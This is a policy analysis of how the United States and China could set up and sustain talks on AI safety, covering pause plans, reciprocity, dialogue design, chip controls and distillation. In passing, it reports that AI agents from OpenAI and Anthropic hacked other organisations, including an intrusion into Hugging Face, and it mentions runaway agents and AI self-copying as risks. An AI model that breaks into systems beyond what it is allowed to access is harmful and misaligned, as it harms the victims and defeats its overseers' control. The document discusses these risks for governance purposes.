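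The obvious worry is that chips outside the inspected sites could be used in secret. The summary acknowledges that a pause cannot stop every covert project, and that the risk of someone secretly developing superintelligence grows the longer the pause lasts. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as fundamentally an arms-control deal, in which each country accepts joint regulation so that it doesn't have to worry about the other cutting corners. Kimmel objects on political grounds, because he thinks China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain it and is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control needs.

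Kokotajlo now favours a different order. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he says the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. The plan therefore depends less on a treaty. However, the argument weakens as Chinese developers catch up, because those that have caught up no longer depend on American progress.

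A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, has a similar aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People would keep access to the AI applications they already use. The restrictions would last until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

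Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more cautious. The think tank published it in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. It wants the two governments to discuss slowing down, without requiring either to agree to a pause. It proposed five results for that month's talks:

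- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would justify slowing development;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that developers should publish research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and on keeping models under control;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi.

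The presidents agreed on an incident channel and a further exchange, but neither government has said that pacing is on the agenda. The other proposals were still open at the end of November.

The proposal on research would work as parallel action. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from publishing alignment research even if China published none, because Chinese developers could use it to make their open-weight models safer. Defining a threat would take more negotiation. The think tank builds on a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which asked for a distinction between real security threats and mere technological competition. A narrow definition would let officials discuss when to slow down without committing them to do so.

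The American side had suggested a much weaker arrangement, in which laboratories in both countries would police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. On 8 September Bessent also rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Chinese officials think the same about the Americans, both countries will keep developing AI at full speed even if both would rather slow down together.

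### Why small steps can help rivals

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of this kind of trap during the Cold War. In his 1962 scheme of graduated reciprocation, one government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in kind, without demanding a particular response. If the rival makes a concession too, the next one can be larger. If not, the first government has lost little, because Osgood advised against any concession that would leave a country unable to defend itself.

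Supporters of the idea often point to 1963. That June, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric nuclear tests, and in August the two superpowers and Britain signed the partial test ban. McGuire attributes the treaty to the shock of the missile crisis. The crisis may have made leaders want an agreement while small gestures gave them a way to begin, but one case cannot show how much each contributed.

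The economist Joel Watson studied a related problem in his work on "Starting Small". Two partners do not know whether the other wants to cooperate, so they begin with low stakes and raise them over time. If one cheats early, the other loses little and learns that its partner is unreliable. But they must not raise the stakes too quickly, or a partner who intends to cheat will cooperate until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

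A side keeps its word when it would gain no more by cheating now than the discounted value of the steps still to come. It discounts future benefits, or counts them for less than present ones, because they arrive later and may never arrive.

Suppose the two governments plan ten exchanges of test results, each worth 1 to each side. A government can cheat by taking the other's results and sending back useless ones. This gains it an extra 0.6, but the other government then ends the exchanges. The table compares these exchanges with a single bargain of the same total value, leaving out discounting for now.

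| When a side cheats | Extra gain | Value of later steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 of 10 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Step 5 of 10 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Step 9 of 10 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Step 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A single bargain worth 10 | 6 | 0 |

Dividing the bargain into steps gives each side a reason to keep to it, even though the total value is the same. A side that cheats at step one gains 0.6 but forfeits 9 in later steps, whereas cheating in the single bargain gains 6 and forfeits nothing because no steps follow.

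This assumes that the other side notices the cheating. If it might not, a side that cheats at step one still expects to lose more than it gains as long as the chance of being caught is above about 7 percent. By step nine that chance has to be above 60 percent, because the cheating side has so little left to lose. Verification therefore matters more as the exchange nears its end.

The last row for the ten steps shows a serious problem. A side that cheats at step ten loses nothing, so each side can expect the other to cheat then. But that leaves no later cooperation to lose by cheating at step nine, so both will cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so two perfectly calculating rivals who know which step is the last would never begin. Real governments probably don't reason this strictly, but their incentive to cheat grows as the end approaches.

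The problem goes away if there is no known last step. Suppose each side values every further step at a fraction *d* of the one before it, mainly because the relationship might break down in the meantime. All future steps together are then worth *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 0.6, the gain from cheating on a small exchange, whenever *d* is at least 0.375. So cooperation on small exchanges can continue even if each government thinks the next one has only a 40 percent chance of happening. If *d* is 0.75, the future is worth 3, which is more than enough to deter cheating that gains 0.6 but not enough to deter cheating that gains 6.

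This is a good reason to schedule the next meeting before the current one ends. Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue for practical reasons in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, and the example gives another reason for one. A threat to walk out, like a known last step, shortens the time the two sides can expect to keep working together.

Advanced AI could also create a last step. If a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will no longer need the other's cooperation, it will see little value in later steps just when it could gain the most by cheating. This makes a pause the hardest agreement to sustain by goodwill and repetition, and explains why Plan A relies so heavily on inspectors. Parallel action is at the other extreme. It gives governments little reason to cheat, because one that wants a safety test for its own protection gains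 nothing by secretly dropping it. Gradual reciprocity is most useful for measures in between, such as sharing test results, which require each side to give something up, but not enough to decide the competition.

### Conditions from the Chinese side

Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, lists three conditions for cooperation: reciprocity, limited scope and openness to other countries. AI Safety in China notes that such experts do not speak for the government but help shape the debate there.

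Cai uses "reciprocity" to mean that both countries should share information on subjects such as incidents, model evaluation and red-teaming. She says China would not accept a passive place in a risk assessment or compliance system that the United States alone defined. CCTV made this point more sharply, demanding that the United States first prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has restricted American models more than Chinese ones, since it put export controls on Anthropic's models and exempted Chinese open-weight models from its June testing framework. That may be right, but the framework is secret, so Chinese officials have little way to check.

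Reciprocity is hard to reconcile with pure parallel action, in which neither side has to give anything in return. Osgood's approach could combine the two, since one side moves first and hopes the other will respond. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials make such a first move by giving a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and taking questions. The step would be modest, since much about the attack is already public, but the United States would be discussing an American failure before asking about Chinese ones.

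Cai's second condition, bounded scope, would limit the talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and nuclear command. She does not want security to become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. McGuire also wants a narrow agenda, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Both sides may therefore find this condition fairly easy to accept, although Cai includes fraud, which most American proposals leave out.

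Openness to other countries will be more difficult. Cai says global AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of technological powers, while Trump prefers a deal between the two countries and opposes international controls. The two governments could avoid a clash by negotiating alone and publishing whatever others can use, such as a method for testing a model's safeguards. Sun would go further and extend the existing nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, then take it to the United Nations.

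### What to discuss first

One way to find promising subjects is to look for concerns both countries have already put in writing. In a 2025 paper, Saad Siddiqui and co-authors analysed more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the United States and China. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems and the need to involve many kinds of participants in governance.

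This is decent evidence that officials can raise these subjects without causing offence, but weaker evidence that they would reach an agreement, because a policy document shows what a government or company is willing to publish rather than what it would give up. Similar words can also hide different aims. Kimmel points out that "secure and controllable" AI might mean AI that protects its users, or domestic technology that is safe from foreign threats. The documents also predate the Mythos announcement and the hacking incidents of 2026, which have made cyberattacks and runaway agents more urgent.

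In 2026, Kimmel took a more direct approach and asked 7 former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and 6 people involved in Track II talks or AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects from 1 to 5. They rated each subject on feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress on it, and on value, meaning its importance for reducing serious risks. Some of the subjects came from the Siddiqui study.

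The former officials rated only two subjects above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every subject. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the top subjects were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He suggests a working group that starts with exchanges of information that demand little of either side and later moves to closer cooperation.

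The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through his professional contacts and referrals. In a group of seven, one person changing a rating from 2 to 5 moves the average by more than 0.4 points, so small differences between subjects mean very little. Kimmel also had no group of Chinese officials, whose view of what is feasible matters just as much. The gap between his two groups is still informative, since those who had negotiated with China expected less from a government dialogue than those who discuss AI safety unofficially, perhaps because they had seen more talks fail.

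Other sources support his general conclusion. Xiao also thinks misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and suggests starting with cyber risks and biological misuse. Asia Society considers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks possibly the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants such capabilities to spread. It is warier of starting with cyber risks, because the United States has accused China of hacking American critical infrastructure. Xiao also lists child protection and employment as less sensitive subjects on which the governments could show goodwill. However, success on them would be weak evidence that the two countries can handle more dangerous subjects.

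Biological misuse by non-state actors looks like the best first technical subject because both governments want to prevent it for their own reasons. They could begin by taking parallel steps and agree on narrow red lines later. Nuclear risk is a good subject to discuss alongside it because a written understanding already exists. On cyber, they could start with flaws in widely used open-source software and leave their own cyber operations for later. The future of open-weight models would be a poor first subject because China would suspect an attack on its developers' business. Neither government would have to decide now whether it would ever accept a slower pace of AI development.

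## Setting up a dialogue that keeps meeting

In April 2024, a month before American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* argued that the two powers most needed regular, structured talks. The governments held only that meeting. Discussing biological misuse, or any other technical subject, will take several rounds, because officials will probably spend the first few working out what the other side means by its terms. The two governments therefore need to establish regular meetings before they can expect much else, and they have a poor record of keeping such meetings going.

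### What interrupted earlier talks

The closest precedent for a narrow, regular dialogue is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which is more than two decades old. Under the agreement, officers from the two armed forces meet every year to discuss how their ships and aircraft can operate safely near each other. But after meeting in December 2021, they did not meet again until April 2024, in Honolulu. The Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World covered the resumption.

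In August 2022 China cancelled the MMCA meetings because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, not because of a dispute about safety at sea. It also suspended law-enforcement and climate talks, as Kimmel recounts. When Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to resume military talks, the officers could return to an existing agreement. The MMCA shows that a standing mechanism can recover from a crisis, which the Geneva channel never did, but not that a narrow scope and a regular schedule will protect a dialogue while the crisis lasts.

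The climate talks are a more worrying precedent for AI. Both governments had an interest in the subject and it had no connection with Taiwan, but China suspended the talks anyway, probably because Washington valued them. AI talks would be exposed in the same way, because the more one side wants them, the more effectively the other can punish it by suspending them.

The Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defence ministries, was meant for crises. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on it, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington also went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan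 Island in 2001. The Defense Telephone Link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

Better equipment would shorten the notice, but it wouldn't make anyone answer. Elmgren and Koh recommend using any AI channel routinely and giving it to civilian agencies, because they expect political shocks to disrupt military institutions most. The case for civilian agencies is only partly convincing, since the climate talks were civilian too. Routine use seems more promising, because if two offices exchange messages every week, someone has to decide to stop replying, and the other side will notice within days.

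During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Investigators can sometimes trace a theft to a group of hackers, but they can rarely prove why a government wanted the files. An AI dialogue would do better to record actions that each government can show it has taken, such as naming a contact or handing over a test method. If it starts with a pledge about motives, each side will soon be able to accuse the other of breaking the pledge and use that as an excuse to stop meeting.

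### A standing dialogue on risks and incidents

Godek and Elmgren take the MMCA as the model for their U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. They think the two countries can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. Their dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
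- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Officials could try out a review on a past incident. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face. Both countries would therefore have something to contribute to a discussion of how the defenders found and stopped it.

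A coordinating group, led by representatives each government appoints, would run the dialogue. Godek and Elmgren compare this with the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the cabinet-level talks of the Obama years, in which the Treasury and State secretaries jointly led the American side. Subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would do the detailed work on military and civilian subjects.

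Cases involving military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone flying too close to a warship, would go to existing defence channels, including the MMCA and the Defense Telephone Link. The two armed forces would not have to invent new procedures, but they would be relying on channels that failed in 2022 and 2023 to handle the most dangerous accidents.

Godek and Elmgren would introduce the dialogue in phases, and the functions suggest an order. Officials can start with definitions and routine exchanges, which they need before they can write a notification procedure that both sides interpret the same way. Formal reviews can wait until there is a new incident. One or two subgroups would probably be enough for the first year, in line with Kimmel's advice to begin with one or two discrete areas.

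The design depends on each government knowing whom to send, which Asia Society's account of overlapping mandates gives reason to doubt. On cyber alone, the National Cyber Director, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency could each claim to lead the American side. In China, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry and the ministries of public security and state security all have a stake. A subgroup with several agencies on each side and nobody in charge would spend its meetings exchanging statements.

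Each government should therefore choose one chair for each subgroup before it first meets, and that chair should be able to speak for the other agencies. Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years to develop. It also thinks the talks could make the Chinese side more organized by concentrating frontier model testing in a smaller, more powerful group of institutes.

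### The mandate and who leads

Neither government has published terms of reference. The closest equivalent is Bessent's statement after the September talks in New York that he hoped to start discussing protocols so that the two sides would agree on the main AI risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors, as reported by the Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Xiao observes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the Americans to shape many of the proposed topics. That may suit American officials at first, but a government will find it easier to abandon an agenda it didn't help write.

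The mandate could fit on one page. It should name the risks the dialogue covers, the officials responsible and the number of rounds a year, and it should exclude chip export controls. It should also state what the officials may agree to without going back to their presidents. Otherwise even a change to a test template could have to wait for the next summit.

The case for leaving the Treasury in charge is that Trump listens to Bessent, and that Bessent already meets He Lifeng through trade consultations. Those consultations had reached their eighth round by September, according to Global Times.

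But the Treasury has few people for this work, and AI talks that depend on trade talks can fail because of tariffs. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, the same month as the planned AI round, and Bessent would not say in September that the two countries had agreed to extend it. His roles also conflict, because he discusses shared safety with He Lifeng while overseeing staff who write restrictions on Chinese companies. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule on chips.

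CAISI could lead a much better technical conversation, but it cannot commit the government to anything. Asia Society says CAISI would also be an awkward diplomatic counterpart because it produces assessments of Chinese models that American politicians use against China. The National Security Agency has skill and influence, but it does offensive as well as defensive cyber work, and Asia Society doubts that it should take part in the first stages. The State Department's arms control bureau would suit talks about escalation better than talks about how companies test and release their products.

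For the incident channel, Elmgren and Koh suggest that each country pair diplomats with specialists. The United States would pair the State Department with CAISI, and China would pair the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration. They point to the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, where the director comes from the State Department and the deputy from the military.

The same division could work for the whole dialogue under its present leaders. Bessent and He would settle political disputes and attend perhaps one round a year. A deputy from CAISI and one from the Cyberspace Administration would chair the technical work and prepare the rounds. The talks would still have the advantage of a Treasury lead, someone close to the president who wants them to succeed, but they would not depend entirely on his schedule. If the American deputy is a career official, he or she would also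 have a fair chance of staying in the post after the next president takes office in January 2029. Without such a deputy, a dialogue led by the Treasury would probably end up like the Geneva channel.

### People, dates and paper

The same few specialists should attend every round, so that tests don't have to be explained again each time. Asia Society will be watching whether Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on a UN advisory body on AI, attends, as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side. The equivalent sign from Washington would be the attendance of CAISI staff who are allowed to answer questions.

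So far, the talks have been scheduled around the presidents' meetings. In September Bessent said officials would meet again in about two months in Shenzhen, where the APEC summit was to be held. The next summit has become less certain. Trump had said that Xi would come to the G20 in Miami, but on 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek news site MyPortal.

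Summits are useful because they give ministries a deadline, and Kimmel argues that signals from leaders give officials political cover to do practical work. But if a round takes place only when the presidents meet, a cancelled summit cancels the round too. Each year, the two governments could instead set dates for two rounds in the following year, and agree that whoever postpones a round must propose a new date within a month. They could also agree to meet online or in a third country when a visit would be politically embarrassing, as Xiao recommends for scientists.

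After each round, both governments should publish the same short text, listing who attended, what they exchanged and when they will meet next. It should include any definitions they agree on, in both languages. Without such a text, an agreement can depend on one official's word, as with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Diplomats can spend most of a meeting arguing over the adjectives in a joint text, but a factual list leaves them less to argue about, and the two sides can record their disagreements in a confidential annex.

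Much of the work will happen between rounds of dialogue. Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and develop them into a crisis mechanism. She also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly. In quiet months, the contacts could tell each other about new regulations, newly published tests and staff changes. Through these routine messages, each office would learn who answers at the other end and how quickly.

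Deciding how to include companies is harder. Asia Society notes that the expertise in building and testing frontier models rests with small teams at the leading laboratories, so officials need those teams' help. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in the subgroups. Kimmel suggests that the US government first ask for public comments, as it did for its planned Board of Trade with China after the May summit. It could ask, for example, which safety efforts will be less successful without the Chinese government's involvement.

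Kimmel wants governments to keep the decisions for themselves, with good reason. Companies can profit from rules that burden their rivals, and they may be reluctant to discuss a weakness in their own model in front of a competitor. They could brief their own government before a round of talks and send specialists to answer technical questions, but only officials would sit in the coordinating group.

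### What unofficial talks contribute

Track II talks continued while the official channel was closed. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 of them between China and the West. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issued statements from Ditchley Park in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. One of the red lines the scientists proposed in Beijing was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Such statements do not bind any laboratory, but they show officials that respected scientists in both countries will publicly endorse the same text.

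The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University have run another dialogue series since October 2019. According to Brookings, participants found that they needed two glossaries of AI terms, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. Two glossaries are more useful to a negotiator than one because they show where the two sides use the same word differently. The series also led to a Brookings paper on misuse by non-state actors, which builds on remarks by Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden. A month after the May summit, the Tsinghua centre published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which opens with the presidents' decision to start official talks.

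China-US Focus notes that experts in other exchanges have simulated conflicts involving AI, and considers this especially valuable. The simulations could supply some of the concrete scenarios that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council finds missing from the debate on military AI. The same article expects Track II to remain more productive than official talks on military AI, and doubts the value of an incident hotline given what happened to earlier ones. Track II may be more productive for developing ideas, but a hotline needs officials who can speak for their governments.

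Chinese experts have fairly direct access to officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the creation of CnAISDA elevated three people: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue is also the founding dean, and Fu the honorary dean, of a Tsinghua institute that the Foreign Ministry relies on for expertise. An idea these people bring home from a Track II meeting can reach a ministry within days.

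The American route depends more on individuals. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to China about two weeks before the May summit and making the American case on loss of control as private experts. Elmgren also co-wrote the proposals for both the standing dialogue and the incident channel. But Asia Society writes that American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

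It is hard to tell how much influence any of this has had. China's official framework of AI risks covers loss of control and help with weapons, as the scientists' statements do, but its drafters could have taken both from many other sources. Officials could make Track II more useful by giving it assignments. For example, they might ask the Brookings and Tsinghua group to compare definitions of an AI incident, and send junior staff to listen. They would also have to reassure participants. Xiao says researchers should not have to worry that joining good-faith talks will make future travel or exchanges harder.

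### Whether talks only buy time

Some American critics think China will give up very little in direct talks and gain from prolonging them. As Kimmel summarises the argument, drawn-out negotiations delay changes to a status quo that China likes in some areas. They also let a government look responsible and have something to announce at a summit. He adds that the United States may have the same reasons to talk without acting.

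Kimmel replies that cooperation on shared risks is still possible despite these complaints. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, gives a more hard-headed answer in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). She says talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going", and that a country that stays away cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument supports talking even to a rival who concedes nothing, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. American officials who want frank technical exchanges should probably not repeat it in public.

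The objection is strongest when one side holds back a measure for the sake of the talks. Xiao, for instance, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a round of talks. If Washington agreed to that, Beijing could delay new sanctions by scheduling meetings. If neither side holds anything back, stalling gains Beijing little beyond publicity. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, which suggests that the dialogue was not restraining American officials.

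Talks can also seem unproductive and still lead to progress later. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with producing the nuclear statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima six months later. The public record doesn't show how much the meeting contributed, and officials may have negotiated the statement elsewhere. A reasonable precaution is to review the dialogue after three or four rounds. If neither side has told the other anything that wasn't already public, the ministers can stop attending and leave the contact points in place.

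### Signs that it is working

The most convincing sign that the dialogue can keep meeting would be a round of talks held on its published date during a quarrel, such as in the week after an American arms sale to Taiwan or new Chinese export controls. A round held in a calm month would be much weaker evidence. If a quarrel forces a postponement, announcing a new date at the same time would still be an improvement on the 2022 suspension.

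Outsiders could also check whether the two governments publish matching texts, whether the same technical officials attend consecutive rounds, and whether a working group meets without a minister present. After a change of Treasury secretary or president, they could check whether the next round goes ahead under the old mandate. Officials will know whether their contact on the other side still replies during a dispute, but outsiders probably won't.

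By early December 2026 the dialogue had not clearly passed any of these tests. The presidents met three days after the new chip rules, but they had other reasons to hold a summit, including trade. The working round reportedly planned for 27 November would have been better evidence, but neither government has confirmed that it took place.

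## Whether to link the talks to chips, model copying and sanctions

The same officials handle the AI talks and three disputes over technology, on the same calendar. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, and Bessent has raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. The two governments can keep the talks separate, so that officials discuss safety whatever happens in these disputes. Or they can negotiate a package deal in which, for example, one side makes a concession on safety and the other makes one on chips.

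### What a package deal does to incentives

A package deal can make agreement possible when neither part would be accepted alone. Suppose the United States wants China to adopt a safety measure. The United States would gain 5 from it, but China would gain 1 and lose 3, so China would refuse. If the United States adds access to chips, from which China gains 3 and the United States loses 2, the United States comes out ahead by 3 and China by 1.

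| | Net value to China | Net value to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measure alone | −2 | 5 |
| Chip access alone | 3 | −2 |
| Both together | 1 | 3 |

The drawback is that each side may start creating things to trade. Suppose China would gain 2 from another safety measure and lose 1. China should adopt it anyway, but if the United States has already made a concession for one measure, Chinese officials have a reason to wait for another offer. American officials have a reason to impose restrictions that they can give up later. There are signs of this outside AI. On 30 November the US government warned American companies about the growing risks of doing business in China. A former senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the warning was meant to give Washington leverage against China's control of critical minerals, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri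 penale și interdicții de călătorie*.

A package is also easier to break. If it has three parts, each with an independent 80 percent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all three will last is only 51 percent. If the parts are kept separate, one can fail without ending the others.

Chips are also awkward to trade because China could drop a safety measure a month after delivery, and the United States could not take the chips back. Rented computing power would suit a package deal better, because the data centre's operator can cut off access if China breaks the deal.

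The United States has bargained over an export control before. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes these controls, extended restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own at least half of. That November it suspended the rule for one year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). The deal was not about AI safety, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to think that other controls are negotiable too.

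### What Chinese companies can buy and rent

Since January 2026, Chinese companies have had a realistic chance of buying the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Until then, the US Bureau of Industry and Security denied licences by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, under several conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

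According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chip industry. If he is right, offering more H200s would do little to persuade China to show restraint. The United States would probably have to offer better chips, and Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against that.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. They could still rent computing power from foreign data centres, although the bureau now argues that some of these arrangements already needed a licence. On 16 November it restricted renting too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.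 The main provisions, as law firms summarise them in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), are:

- **Data centres anywhere in the world.** Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that they know will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count as one.
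- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.
- **Recommendation software.** Computing power used only to suggest products or content to users is exempt from the data-centre rule.
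- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Above that level, the bureau will review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them all, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). That discretion makes it tempting to link licences to the talks, because American officials could approve a few before a round, or delay some after a bad one, without changing any published rule.

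China responded the next day. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the presidents' "important consensus". The ministry asked the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if Washington did not.

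The Foreign Ministry had used the same phrase, "important consensus", in July to describe what Trump and Xi had agreed on AI. If Chinese officials treat chips and AI safety as parts of one understanding between the presidents, they have an argument for suspending the AI talks over chips. They had not made that argument by early December.

### How distillation works and what it proves

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and records the answers. It then trains its own model, adjusting the weights so that the model gives similar answers. For example, it might collect worked solutions to 100,000 programming problems, discard those that fail a test, and train on the rest. The developer never needs access to the original model's weights, so keeping them on a secure server does not prevent distillation.

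Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Trump administration officials, American security agencies and leading AI companies have accused Chinese firms of doing this systematically, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. China calls the accusations groundless.

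An American company can look for distillation in its own records. Thousands of new accounts that send similar questions around the clock would be suspicious, and payment details or network addresses might connect them to a particular firm. Such records can be good evidence that someone is collecting answers, but they are much weaker evidence of how far a rival's model depends on those answers, because the rival holds the full training data.

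A Chinese model's strength is even weaker evidence of distillation. Xiao writes that the debate in Washington over distillation intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came surprisingly close to the American frontier. But Moonshot could have got that close through its own research, distillation or both.

The two governments can discuss how model copying affects safety before they settle this dispute. A developer that trains on another model's helpful answers but leaves out its refusals may copy the model's abilities without its safeguards. American and Chinese specialists could compare ways of adding safeguards to a distilled model without agreeing on whether anyone had stolen anything. They could share test questions and a scoring method fairly safely, but they would need to be careful with model answers, because thousands of answers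 from an American model could serve as training data.

### Sanctions on the companies whose experts may be needed

Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3, according to Xiao. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". China has also vowed to retaliate if Washington targets its AI companies, The Business Times reports.

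Sanctions could damage the talks more directly than chip controls, because they might fall on the laboratories whose specialists are needed to discuss testing. Financial sanctions usually prohibit Americans from dealing with the target, so an American tester might need legal permission even to compare methods with a sanctioned company. The Treasury could reduce this problem by exempting safety exchanges organised by the two governments when it imposes any sanctions.

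The threat of sanctions is harder to separate from the talks because Bessent's department administers financial sanctions. Even if he never mentions them in a meeting on AI, He Lifeng knows that Bessent can recommend them.

Chinese retaliation could also keep American experts away. The 30 November warning listed prosecution, asset seizure and bans on leaving China among the risks to American companies and their staff. A laboratory might reasonably hesitate to send its best testers to a round in Beijing if Washington had just sanctioned a Chinese competitor.

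### Different reasons for keeping the tracks apart

McGuire wants both tighter export controls and narrow safety talks. He argues that the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). He would keep chips out of the talks but use chip controls to change what China is willing to agree to later.

MacCarthy and Schonander want a cleaner separation between safety talks and chip policy. They reject any bargain in which China gets more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open models. They also say the United States should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, which is the purpose of export controls. In their view, members of Congress who want tougher controls could still support such talks because the talks would not require any concession on chips.

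Bessent sees an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which gives another reason to refuse a trade. If he is right, chip controls are a safety measure, and relaxing them could make the United States less safe even if China kept its side of the bargain.

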